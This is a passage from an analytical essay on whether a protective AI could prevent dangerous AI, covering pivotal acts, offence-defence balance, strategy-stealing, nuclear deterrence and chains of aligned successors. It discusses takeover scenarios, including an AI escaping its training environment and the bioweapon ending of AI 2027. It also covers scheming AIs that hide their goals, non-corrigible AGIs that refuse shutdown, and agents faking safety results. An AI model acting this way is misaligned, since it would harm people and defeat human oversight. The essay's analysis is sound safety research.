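Developers could also try to enhance human intelligence directly. Arbital counts this as a candidate only if the best enhanced humans become qualitatively smarter than the smartest unenhanced people. An expensive method that added five IQ points and didn't work reliably on people who were already very smart would not count. A widely used gene therapy that brought everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 would be a borderline case.

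The main attraction of making people smarter is that it may not require a powerful AI, so nobody would have to trust a machine with dangerous abilities. An AI that could design nanotechnology might speed it up, though. Smarter people could judge AI designs better, and they might negotiate agreements that everyone else has failed to reach.

Enhanced people would also be better at building AI, including the dangerous kind, so the outcome would depend heavily on who they were and what they wanted. If enhancement worked only on embryos, the first people to benefit would need about twenty years to grow up. Yudkowsky forecasts that several developers will be able to destroy the world long before then, so something else would have to prevent that in the meantime.

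### Solving alignment and giving the solution away

An AI might find a reliable method of alignment, which its owners could publish for everyone to use. Yudkowsky thinks that simple, robust methods exist in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The difficulty is finding those methods before someone builds a dangerous AI.

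The AI would have to do original research on how to build minds, which is close to the ability that makes AI dangerous. People would also need a way to check its answers, since a misaligned AI could propose a method with a hidden flaw. Barnett and Scher recommend preparing well-defined research projects for such systems in advance, because expert human labour will be scarce when the systems arrive.

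A published solution to alignment would make many projects safe without anyone having to find them. If it came with a test for misalignment, the test would help with judging the other projects. But no one would have to use the solution, and a developer in a hurry might skip it if it added months to a project. Developers with bad intentions might gladly adopt it, which is how Herd's scenario of many people controlling aligned systems begins.

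If most of the danger comes from developers who would gladly build safe AI if they knew how, giving them a cheap method might prevent most of it while doing very little damage. It would do little to stop people who want to use AI as a weapon.

### One strategic capability

The remaining route uses an AI that is less than superintelligent. In a chapter on how a US national AI project might try to control AI development worldwide, Barnett and Scher suggest that aiming for a specific strategic capability may be much safer than building a superintelligence and then using it to develop some unspecified advantage. A narrower aim could keep the AI's abilities lower and so reduce the risk of misalignment. They therefore ask, "What intelligence level is needed for this strategic advantage?"

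Barnett and Scher give no figure for how capable the AI would need to be, and there may not be a single one, because the means they list call for different abilities. For example, an AI might be far above human level at persuasion and still be useless for building defences. They write that the project could demonstrate what it has, credibly promise to share the benefits and not to attack, convince other governments that misalignment is a serious risk, or develop strong defensive technology. They also ask whether manipulation and persuasion could be enough without any physical attack, whether cyber attacks would be enough, and whether other countries could retaliate.

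Economic power is perhaps the least alarming of these means. AI systems that could replace human workers might give their owner a large economic lead without becoming any more capable, and the owner could then turn that lead into stable control. This would be slow unless growth were extraordinary. A country whose economy grew by 10% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3% would need more than ten years to double its size relative to the others. At 30% a year, it would need about three. The owner could use its wealth to pay for inspectors, buy up chips and win the cooperation of other governments, but it would still have to find out which projects are dangerous, and rivals with similar AI workers would get richer too.

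Barnett and Scher favour an international halt instead of this strategy, which they suspect may be fundamentally flawed because advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own. They also ask what a successful project would do next, including how it would reach a state with no significant yearly risk of extinction and how little it could interfere in other countries while keeping the world stable. Whoever gained an advantage over rivals would still have to find dangerous projects, judge them and keep stopping them.

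### Would the act buy enough time?

Several of these routes aim to gain time for a better solution. An essay first published as *A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time*, later retitled *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, questions whether they would gain much. It considers a limited AI whose only purpose is to take the pressure off its designers while they work on another AI. It assumes, in the plan's favor, that an augmentation project has already produced smarter humans and that the limited AI removes all external time pressure.

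Internal pressure may still rush the designers into choosing the next AI's goals before anyone has examined them properly. For example, a coalition might be about to split, or its leaders might fear that people with other values will soon replace them. The essay concludes that people should start studying now which goals would be safe to aim for, instead of counting on a calm period later.

One reply is that an act can change the outcome without gaining much calendar time. Arbital counts the upload project as a pivotal act even though it stops no rival, because the researchers would gain about 190 years of their own time for each week outside. But running faster would not relieve pressures within the group. Fifty people would live through nine years during their supervisors' eight-hour working day, and they could fall out with one another in that time.

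A permanent block also isn't obviously better. Arbital describes prevention as preferably temporary, presumably because a permanent block would keep out good superintelligences as well as hostile ones. A temporary block is enough if something lasting follows it, so the objection that a block is only temporary is strong against any plan that ends with shutting down rivals. It is much weaker against a plan made by people who have already worked out what they will do next and are likely to keep talking to each other while they do it.

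### If a weak AI could do it, why haven't people?

Yudkowsky argues that an AI that is safe merely because it is weak cannot do anything powerful enough to prevent every other AGI. If some weak act were enough, people could do it today. He thinks nobody has managed to name such an act because none exists. One plan he considers inadequate is to have GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public debate. He thinks that would be "cool", but another company could still destroy the world six months later.

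This argument doesn't account well enough for the difference between what people can do and how much of it they can do. A skilled inspector can review the records of one data centre, but no government could hire enough inspectors to review the records of all of them every day. An AI no smarter than an inspector could do it by running in a million copies. In other cases, people already have the power to act and only need to agree to use it. Governments could stop AI development tomorrow if they all wanted to, and an AI that demonstrated the danger convincingly might change their minds without being especially powerful in other respects.

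Yudkowsky would answer that the people building dangerous AI are about as capable as those trying to stop them, and don't want to be stopped. They could use weak AI too, for instance to disguise what their data centres are doing. This is a strong objection to any plan that relies on outwitting opponents who have the same tools. It is weaker if the protector has far more computing power, legal access to the data centres, or the support of chip makers. A weak AI does have to add something that people lack, but that could be labour or evidence instead of a dangerous level of intelligence. Whether such a system could do enough before dangerous ones exist is a separate question.

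### Routes and functions

No single route covers all five functions, so a workable plan would probably combine several. For example, a strategic lead might hold rivals back while uploaded or enhanced researchers worked on alignment.

| Route | Find projects | Judge the danger | Stop projects | Keep it up | Keep damage acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying the hardware | Finds chips, whoever owns them | Skipped: treats all GPUs alike | Yes, by force | Only by standing guard or striking again | No, every GPU user suffers |
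| Uploaded researchers | No | Perhaps, through their research | No | Only while rivals lack uploads | Probably, unless brain scans lead to dangerous AI |
| Enhanced humans | No | Better, after a long delay | Perhaps, by negotiation | Depends on what they build or agree | Probably |
| Publishing an alignment solution | Unnecessary for willing developers | Yes, if it includes a test | Prevents accidents, not misuse | Yes, if it also works on later systems | Yes, apart from misuse |
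| One strategic capability | Partly, by paying for inspection | No | Perhaps, by persuasion, incentives or pressure | Only while the lead lasts | Depends on the means |

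## Could a protective AI hold off hostile systems and rival states?

How capable a protective AI has to be depends on who is working against it. An AI that could shut down a hostile system running on a few hundred stolen chips might fail against one backed by a government's data centres. An AI that could beat both might still be unable to make a nuclear power give up its own project. Security scholars discuss such contests in terms of the offence-defence balance, meaning how much effort defence takes compared with the attack it must stop. If defence takes little effort, a protector may need only a modest lead, but if attack takes little effort, even a very large lead may not be enough.

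### Why good AI might not stop bad AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that in many scenarios well-behaved AI systems would fail to keep badly behaved ones in check, despite the common hope that they will. His reasons are that attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust a good AGI enough to let it act, and the defenders may lack resources. He adds that it may be necessary to prevent bad AGIs from existing at all, which is harder than fighting them one by one.

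Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He sees three approaches that might. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI. They could defend themselves with a friendly AGI that is not corrigible, so it would not let people correct it or shut it down. Or they could build an enormous defence system after an AGI caused a disaster. He thinks all three are unlikely to happen, because safe and powerful AGI is hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use it aggressively, and an imperfect attempt could be disastrous.

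The lack of trust may be reasonable. A deceptive AGI would ask for the same powers as an honest one, so people who can't tell them apart have good reason to refuse both. An AGI could get around the refusal by acting without permission, but then nobody could stop it if it was wrong about something important.

Some of this is a problem of will rather than capability. An AI may be past the protective threshold even if its own directors are too timid to use it. But if foreign governments or network owners refuse to let it in, their refusal counts as opposition that the AI needs more capability to overcome.

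### A defender that has to obey the law

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) ask what a defensive AI would be allowed to do. They assume that it follows its owners' intentions, is powerful enough to take over the world, and faces a hostile AI of similar power. They wrote this forum analysis partly with AI help and call their estimates speculative, but it discusses the law in unusual detail.

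A hostile AI can copy itself onto any server it hacks, hire people with stolen money and manipulate anyone useful to it. But a defensive AI effectively has to stay within the law, because its owners are liable for what it does and the public might turn against it if it broke the law. Barten and Martin can imagine a backlash so strong that the AI would have to take over the world to keep breaking the law even slightly.

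They distinguish five legal forms that a defensive AI could take, modelled on the organisations that already fight hostile people.

| Legal form | What it may do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' systems | Has few rights outside those systems |
| Police | Use public powers against lawbreakers | Acts only after someone breaks a law, and only on its own territory |
| Army | Act abroad, under the law of war | Does not normally act against its own citizens, and may start a war |
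| Security service | Run secret operations at home or abroad, possibly outside local law | Risks escalation if anyone discovers it |
| Sovereign | Do anything the constitution allows, after taking over the functions of a state | May need a democratic mandate of its own |

Each form leaves gaps. An AI that gained power entirely by persuasion might never give the police a reason to act, and one that stayed abroad would be out of their reach. Consent from the hostile AI's owner would help, and an owner who had lost control of the AI would probably consent. But other owners might want their AI to take over, or might not believe that it was dangerous.

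Barten and Martin also argue that an aligned AI makes little difference to whether anyone can block a project before launch. Governments can already block projects without AI if they have political support. If they don't, blocking a project is illegal, so a law-abiding AI can't do it either. This seems right about legal authority, but an AI could find projects that governments don't know about, or produce evidence that builds political support.

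The law also gives defenders some advantages. A lawful AI can have money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities without stealing or hiding. Whether these advantages outweigh an attacker's freedom to ignore the law depends mostly on who runs the defence. A private company would have little authority outside its own network, while a coalition of governments could change many of the rules. Barten and Martin warn, however, that loosening the rules for defensive AI might itself be dangerous.

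### The single domain theorem

Safety engineers often rely on the Swiss cheese model, in which every layer of defence has holes but an attack rarely gets through all of them. Barten and Martin think this model can fail. According to their "single domain theorem", an attacker defeats the entire defence if it can win in one domain and winning there is enough for takeover.

The theorem only restates its definitions. If winning in a domain is sufficient for takeover and the attacker can win there, then the attacker can take over. The theorem doesn't establish whether any such domain exists or whether a hostile AI could win in it, which are the difficult questions.

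In the post's example, an AI escapes from its training environment, convinces a person to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. This attack involves computer security, persuasion and the control of weapons, and a defender who held any one of the three could interrupt it. What looks like a single domain may therefore be a series of steps, several of which are vulnerable to a defender.

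Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has pointed out that defenders need not be defeated just because one domain favours attackers, since other domains can compensate. Cannons made castles obsolete, for instance, but it isn't clear that physical warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to a domain that nothing else can compensate for.

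Plausible candidates for such a domain include biology, which Barten and Martin rate as strongly favouring attackers at present, and nuclear weapons, which Herd, in a comment on their post, calls the biggest risk. A protective AI must also meet a stricter standard than the theorem suggests, because it has to prevent irreversible catastrophes as well as takeovers. If an AI released a pathogen that killed everyone, protection would have failed completely, even if that AI never controlled anything.

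The theorem is still a useful reason not to judge a defence by its average performance across domains. A defence that is excellent in nine domains and hopeless in the tenth may be worse than one that is good in all ten.

### A hundred attempts

Attackers can often try again after a failure, but a defender may not be able to. Suppose hostile systems make 100 attempts at an irreversible catastrophe, each with an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To bring that down to 1%, the defender would have to cut the chance of success for each attempt to about one in 10,000.

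The result depends heavily on assuming that the attempts are independent and that nobody learns from them. In every case in the illustrative figures below, the first attempt has a 1% chance of success unless the defender catches it early.

| What happens over 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Attackers learn: each attempt raises the next one's chance by a hundredth of its value | 82% |
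| Attempts are independent and nobody learns | 63% |
| There is a 10% chance that the world has a common weakness, which gives each attempt a 10% chance, and otherwise none can work | 10% |
| The defender catches nine in ten attempts before they start | 10% |
| The defender learns: each failure cuts the next attempt's chance by a tenth | 10% |
| All attempts succeed or fail together | 1% |

Attempts would probably be correlated to some extent. Hostile systems from similar training might have similar abilities and try similar things, so if the first fifty fail, the next fifty are less likely to succeed. This makes the 63% figure too pessimistic. However, correlation among the defences makes attacks more likely to succeed. An attack that has to get past three independent layers, each of which misses one attack in ten, succeeds once in a thousand attempts, but it might succeed once in ten if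 all three layers run on the same AI model and share its blind spots.

Early detection helps by stopping attempts before they start and by giving the defender failures to learn from. Barten and Martin think early failures are plausible. An AI that expects its developers to replace it within months may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat, and it may overestimate its chances. An attacker that hides and gathers resources until it is ready would give the defender much less to learn from.

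Even if each hostile system is unlikely to succeed, the overall risk grows with the number of attempts, which keeps rising as long as people can build new systems. A protector that could stop hostile systems only after they launched would need to remain almost perfect indefinitely. Also limiting who could build them would reduce the number of attempts it faced.

### The advantage of a head start

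There is a strong case that defenders would do well, particularly if they start with most of the world's resources. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group can pursue its goals as effectively as the AI can, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence over the long-run future as the AI, which leaves people with 99% of it. Christiano credits this argument to alignment researcher Jessica Taylor.

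The argument depends on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, where "stealing" means copying. It holds that, for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of flexible influence, which they can decide how to use later. For example, if a misaligned AI gets rich by trading shares, an aligned AI can make money for its owners the same way.

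Christiano points out that a large coalition of people can stop a minority from doing something bad, without having to copy what the minority does. This makes the majority's position stronger than the symmetry argument alone suggests, and it is closer to what a protective AI would do.

Christiano himself lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. The most important, in his view, is that people may be able to build smart AI but not aligned AI, in which case they can't copy any strategy that relies on it. A protective AI is aligned by assumption, so that failure doesn't apply here, but several of the others do:

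- People are fragile. A misaligned AI could threaten to release a plague that would not harm it, and people have no equivalent threat.
- People can be talked into things. If an aligned AI does whatever its owner wants, an attacker can change what it does by persuading the owner.
- A small group can bargain by threatening to destroy everything. If 1% of agents demand an even split and would carry out the threat, the other 99% can't copy them.
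- People spend resources on living well. If the AI puts everything into gaining influence and people put in a tenth of what they have, the AI's share rises from 1% to about 9%.

He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on. That may be right for his question of how much influence people would end up with, but protection is a different question, because people could expect to keep 99% of the future on average and still face a 1% chance of losing all of it. The failures on his list that involve plagues and threats of destruction are the ones a protective AI has to prevent. Surprise also breaks the symmetry, because a hidden attacker can strike people who don't yet know they have an enemy.

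Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written widely on AI risk, replied to Christiano that an AI that respects its owner's wishes will also respect the owner's mistakes, and that a misaligned AI will exploit them. He added that if strategy-stealing proves too hard, it would make more sense to seek a large enough advantage to prevent misaligned AI altogether, or to get governments to coordinate on preventing it. On his view, something like a protective AI becomes more necessary as the case for strategy-stealing weakens.

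In the same discussion, Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, agreed that people who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and weren't fighting each other would probably keep their share. He was less sure how they would reach that position. He worried most about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy misaligned AI anyway.

A large share of resources is also worth less if the defender has to spread it thinly. If the defender has 99 times as much as the attacker but must guard 1,000 separate sites, each site gets about a tenth of what the attacker can bring against it. If the defender can find the attacker and concentrate everything on it, the full 99-to-1 advantage applies. Some defences avoid this problem because they are easy to copy. A software patch takes about as much work to write for a million computers as for one, whereas a thousand sites need a thousand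 times as many armed guards as one site. So a protective AI would benefit most from defences that it can easily copy and from finding attackers early.

### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop. In one of its two endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains the trust of governments and covers the land with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, which spread unnoticed until a chemical spray triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

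Buterin published a reply that July, which Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) reposted with his own objections in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin thinks AI will probably develop more slowly than in the scenario, but he accepts its pace for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today. In the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin thinks a world with that much technology should also be much harder to attack.

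Buterin begins with disease. He estimates that cleaner air might cut the transmission of airborne infections by a factor of four, tests that immediately tell people they are infected by another factor of three, and stronger immune defences by 1.5. Together, these give a factor of 18, and he puts the likely range at 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. Without immunity, one person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others. Reducing that by a factor of 18 would leave one or fewer, so outbreaks would die out or barely sustain themselves, but a factor of 10 would leave 1.2 to 1.8, and measles would still spread. Stopping measles would therefore require a reduction in the upper part of his range, and an engineered pathogen might be more contagious. Buterin admits that these measures would not cover some threats, including insect-sized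 killer drones and mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules.

He acknowledges that he is more optimistic about computer security than most very smart people in the field. He believes that the long-run balance strongly favours defence, because developers with highly capable AI could find the flaws in their software before releasing it. He bases this partly on a falling rate of bugs in a survey he had an AI system compile, which is thin evidence. But he has a good reply to anyone who assumes both superhuman AI and hopelessly insecure software, which is that if millions of superintelligent copies can't write secure code, superintelligence may be less powerful than the scenario assumes.

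He suggests defending people against persuasion by giving them AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. Anyone facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an analyst only slightly less capable.

Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already holds a comfortable position, though he doesn't claim that people would win cleanly. For deterrence to work, local authorities must control physical security without being puppets of the leading AI, the AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not have persuaded everyone that defence is unnecessary.

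Kokotajlo objects that nobody in *AI 2027* has an aligned AI. Misaligned systems would build the air filters and sensors, and they can fund many impressive defences while neglecting the few that would stop them. This is a strong objection to Buterin's reading of the scenario, but it is weaker if a capable aligned AI exists. Kokotajlo accepts that such an AI and the company behind it could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack, such as a biological one.

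The two sides disagree about timing. Kokotajlo thinks an aligned AI that was six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI could think of an attack that nobody had anticipated or sabotage the countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI aligned would set a company back by more than three months. Tom Davidson, a researcher on the pace of AI progress, replied that both a takeover and new physical infrastructure would take years, so a six-month delay would matter much less.

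If Kokotajlo is right about how much alignment slows development, the aligned AI would tend to arrive second, and Buterin's optimism would be justified only on the slower timetable that Davidson describes. Buterin's defences look much more promising if the protective AI comes first, but someone would still have to install them in time. Yudkowsky doubts that this would happen, and asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AI systems had encouraged. His example concerns companies' willingness to build defences rather than their ability, but Buterin's defences depend on both.

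Buterin would rather make potential victims hard to attack than have one powerful authority search everywhere for attackers. Kokotajlo agrees in general but notes that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armour isn't practical. Hardened buildings and secure software reduce a protective AI's need for worldwide surveillance, while hunting attackers requires more intrusive powers but lets the AI concentrate its strength.

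In his comments on Barten and Martin's post, Herd thinks defences of this kind could work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that can invent and plan far better than people. He expects them to add months or years of safety. Barten replied that people disagree about how powerful AI will become and which threats matter most, so for now it makes sense to plan both for a world where attackers have the advantage and for one where defenders do.

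### Could a short lead over rival states be decisive?

A protective AI may also face governments that want to build powerful AI. To stop them, it would need either to persuade them or to hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overrule them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a year or two, or perhaps only months, could give a decisive military advantage. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He expects the resulting superintelligence to then speed up military technology in a similar way. He compares the advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had far more modern weapons than Iraq's large army and routed it within weeks. He thinks the advantage could extend even to nuclear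 forces, for example if better sensors found hidden submarines or tiny drones disabled missile launchers.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang warn of the same possibility, that a state with sole control of superintelligence might dominate all the others. They draw a very different conclusion, however, because they expect rivals to see this coming and act to stop it.

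Whether a short lead widens depends on how capabilities grow. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that steady exponential growth preserves the ratio between leader and follower, while faster-than-exponential growth widens it. The worst case is a sudden leap, in which the first to discover a crucial technique can use it to find all the others.

If capability doubles every six months, a leader six months ahead of its rival is always twice as capable. Suppose instead that capability is inversely proportional to the time left before some date, a simple form of faster-than-exponential growth. Twelve months before that date, a leader six months ahead is only 1.5 times as capable as its rival. One month before, it is seven times as capable. No real process could follow that curve to the end, and once the leader's growth slows, the rival starts to catch up. The leader would have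 to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting one before then.

That conversion may be slow, which is the main reason to doubt that being one level ahead gains much. A better AI model might design a missile shield in a few days, but someone still has to build and test it. Suppose the shield takes two years to build and the rival is six months behind. The rival will have the same level of AI eighteen months before the shield is finished, and can use it to design missiles that get through. Even before then, its slightly weaker AI may be good enough to defend its computers, spot sabotage and copy whatever the leader does. The leader would gain much more if the next level of AI allowed it to deploy a new weapon within weeks.

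Aschenbrenner's comparison to the 1991 Gulf War doesn't settle whether a protective AI could hold off rival states. Iraq was behind in almost every technology and had no nuclear weapons. Today's most plausible rivals would be months behind in one technology, and some of them have nuclear weapons that could destroy the leading state's cities.

#### Nuclear retaliation

To disarm a nuclear power by force, an attacker has to find and destroy nearly every weapon that could be used to retaliate. Suppose a state has 200 warheads on separate launchers, and the leader's AI has a 99% chance of stopping each one, before or after launch, independently of the others. Two would still get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 200 would be only 13%. At 99.9% reliability that chance would rise to 82%, leaving almost a one-in-five chance of losing at least one city. Like a defender facing many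 attempts, the leader may find even a single failure unacceptable.

The independence assumption is doubtful here as well. An AI that was very good at hacking might disable every weapon at once through one flaw in the rival's command system, but a flaw in the leader's plan might leave them all working. The leader couldn't run a full test beforehand, and the rival might have backup systems that nobody outside knew about. If the leader's estimate of 99.9% were only 80% likely to be right, it would be reckless to rely on it.

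Nuclear weapons may not protect a state against every kind of interference, since a government is unlikely to start a nuclear war over an export ban or an unexplained fault in a data centre. The leader in AI might therefore be able to slow a rival's project without disarming the rival. But a protective AI must permanently prevent dangerous AI from arising, and the harder it presses a rival state, the more that state may feel that its survival is at stake.

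#### Attacking before the lead becomes decisive

Rivals who believe the leader will soon be able to dominate them have a reason to act first. Suppose a government considers permanent subjugation ten times as bad as the consequences of attacking the leader's project, including any retaliation. If an attack would reliably prevent subjugation, it becomes worthwhile once the government puts the chance of subjugation above 10%. Confident claims that a short lead would be decisive could therefore help provoke an attack, even if they were false.

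Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using this danger as a deterrent. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that appears close to giving one of them control. Sabotage could begin with espionage and covert interference with training, and escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants or even bombing. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. A threat to sabotage a project is more believable than a threat to destroy whole cities.

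The threat of sabotage can deter a state only if a rival notices the project in time and knows how close it is to success. That is easier with a huge data centre than with a new algorithm running in an existing one. The sabotage must also do real damage without starting a war, and both sides need to understand what would provoke sabotage. Otherwise one government may treat ordinary commercial research as a bid for supremacy, or dismiss a genuine bid as ordinary research. A state that has already moved its trained model to a secret location would be much harder to deter.

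Even if mutual sabotage worked, it would do only part of what a protective AI is supposed to do. It could hold back the largest state projects for as long as rivals stayed watchful, and allow time for negotiation. It would do little about small groups if building dangerous AI became cheap, or about a hostile system that had already escaped. Rivals could also use sabotage to stop a protective AI, since they might be unable to tell it from a bid for domination, and in some cases there might not be much difference.

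#### What each side would need to show

People who think a short lead would be decisive need to show that the leader could turn rapid progress in software into usable power before its rivals caught up, and that it could neutralise nuclear retaliation with a reliability that someone could check in advance. They also need to explain why rivals who saw the lead growing would not attack or sabotage the leader first. Aschenbrenner gives plausible technical routes to such an advantage, but he doesn't establish that it would appear before a realistic lead ran out.

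Those who think one level would gain little have to show that rivals could still detect, copy or block the leader's new capabilities at that level. They also need evidence that submarines, mobile launchers and command systems would remain secure against much better AI. The slow pace of construction supports their view, but a weapon that worked mainly through existing computers could avoid that delay. Showing that no past lead of a few months was decisive is not enough, because no past technology could speed up its own improvement as AI might.

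A protective AI wouldn't have to win this contest if rival states agreed to inspections and limits that also applied to the leader. It would then need to be good at detecting violations, which is still demanding but requires far less power than disarming a nuclear state.

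## Would the AI's own successors be safe?

An AI could stop every rival project and still fail as a protector if it built or approved a dangerous successor of its own. It may be unable to avoid building successors, because an AI that can stop this year's threats may need a stronger replacement in five years.

### A chain of successors

Suppose an aligned AI builds a successor, that successor builds another, and so on, and each aligned AI has a 99% chance of aligning the next. The chance that twenty successors in a row are aligned is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. With a 95% chance at each step, it is about 0.36.

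A constant error rate, like a constant yearly risk of catastrophe, eventually brings the chance of success down to zero. For the chain to last, the error rates have to shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite. If the error rates are e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, the chance that every step succeeds is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃)…, which is at least 1 minus the sum of the error rates. With error rates of 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, the sum is 10%, so the chain has at least a 90% chance of lasting forever.

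The error must shrink fast enough from one generation to the next that the total stays bounded. If the error is 5% divided by the generation number, it starts at 5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, but the sum still grows without limit.

| Error at each step | 20 generations | 100 generations | Endless chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 36% | 0.6% | 0 |
| 1% throughout | 82% | 37% | 0 |
| 5% divided by the generation's number | 83% | 77% | 0, though very slowly |
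| 5%, halving each time | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A real chain might do better than these figures. If people notice a bad successor and shut it down before it gains power, they can try that step again. The chain may also be short. If the fifth generation can solve the problem, for instance by securing a lasting agreement, five steps at 99% each give about a 95% chance of success.

The risk of error could shrink after the first step, because part of the initial risk is doubt about whether the alignment method works at all. If there is a 5% chance that the method is broken, and a broken method fails visibly on the first attempt, then later generations can rely on any method that passes. But a successor that hides its goals would look like a success, and in that case a good record would provide little reassurance.

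*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay, argues that no generation has to align an AI vastly smarter than itself. Each has to align only a slightly more capable one, so the problem need not get much harder with each generation. AI systems might also find it easier than people to interpret another AI, because both might "think" in the same language. This is a decent reason to expect that a chain of safe successors could get started. However, if alignment stays equally hard and the builders stay equally good at it, the error rate stays constant and the chain eventually breaks, so the builders have to get better at alignment faster than it gets harder.

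A chain of successors that starts with the wrong goals probably won't correct itself. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it "fairly foolish" to hope that a misaligned AI could be tricked into believing it wants a wonderful future and would then make itself good as it matures. Turning alien goals into humane ones may be about as hard as building an aligned AI from scratch, and an AI able to do it could probably see through the trick. The remaining case is an AI whose goals start out nearly right.

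### Deferring to AI

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research considers such AIs in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). By deference he means having AIs do virtually all the work of developing more capable and aligned successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. The outside risks include other people's AI going wrong, foreign adversaries and terrorists. People would still decide the big questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth in the long run, and could still correct the AIs or shut them down.

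Greenblatt thinks that deferring to AIs in a rush would be hugely risky and that gaining more time would be much better, but that deferring is probably the best option if nobody can gain that time. People will eventually be unable to control AIs that are much more capable than they are, and a company that insists on checking everything will fall behind one that doesn't.

He would defer only to AIs slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research, its implementation and strategy. He expects these AIs to be qualitatively no more capable than top human experts. His main concern is scheming, in which a misaligned AI pretends to be aligned so that it can gain power later. He expects weaker AIs to be less likely to scheme. They are also easier to oversee during training and do less damage if someone steals them.

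A smarter AI would work faster, but Greenblatt doubts that the extra speed would help much. Even if it did the work 500 times as fast as people instead of 20 times, the developers would still need months beforehand to make the handoff safe. The first AIs could also spend a long time, relative to their own speed, considering whether to hand over to something smarter.

AIs that don't scheme can still be unfit for the job. Greenblatt also wants them to have:

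- good judgement where feedback is poor, for example about when to advance capabilities and when to wait;
- real commitment to doing well at work that nobody can check, such as conceptual research on alignment;
- enough stability to keep these qualities through the equivalent of decades of work, by up to hundreds of thousands of copies that may run at 50 times human speed;
- willingness to let the right people correct them, and values they would still endorse after long reflection.

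One objection is that human experts on AI safety disagree about almost everything, so good judgement in this field must be very hard to achieve. Greenblatt replies that poor judgement, within the range of reasonable experts, might make the work several times slower without ruining it. He adds that any plan relying on human researchers has the same problem. This last point answers people who would rather leave the work to human researchers, but not those who think the whole undertaking is too dangerous.

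Greenblatt hopes that the first AIs don't have to be perfect. He describes an AI as being in the "Basin of Good Deference" if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that its successors are more so. Errors then shrink from one generation to the next. He feels "pretty confident" that something like the basin exists, but he doesn't know how easy it is to get into.

Staying in the basin takes work, which he measures as a tax on the effort that goes into capabilities. The tax might be negligible or well over 100%. At 100%, a careful project needs twelve months to make the progress that a careless rival with the same resources makes in six. It therefore needs a six-month lead or some way to slow the rival down.

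Greenblatt guesses that, after a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month. That figure leaves out the chance of a bad start. Suppose a bad start always ends in catastrophe and a good start does so 10% of the time. If keeping people in charge carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, deference is safer only when the chance of a bad start is below about 22%. If keeping people in charge carries a 15% risk, the limit is about 6%.

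The protective threshold depends heavily on whether the basin is real. If it is, an AI no better than the best human experts might already meet the threshold, given enough of a lead, because its successors could do what it cannot. If it isn't, the AI would have to be able to do the job itself, or people would have to supervise every new generation.

### Passing the buck

Joshua Clymer, also of Redwood Research, had earlier argued that safety researchers should aim to replace themselves safely with AI instead of trying to align superintelligence directly. He calls this "passing the buck". By his definition, a company has passed the buck when AI agents do most of its software research and human oversight has little effect on safety.

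This can happen without anyone deciding on it. In one of Clymer's examples, agents perform 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day. Looking at each task for just one minute would take 21 people a full working day. A person may still press the "approve" button, but nobody would know if the agents were faking their safety results.

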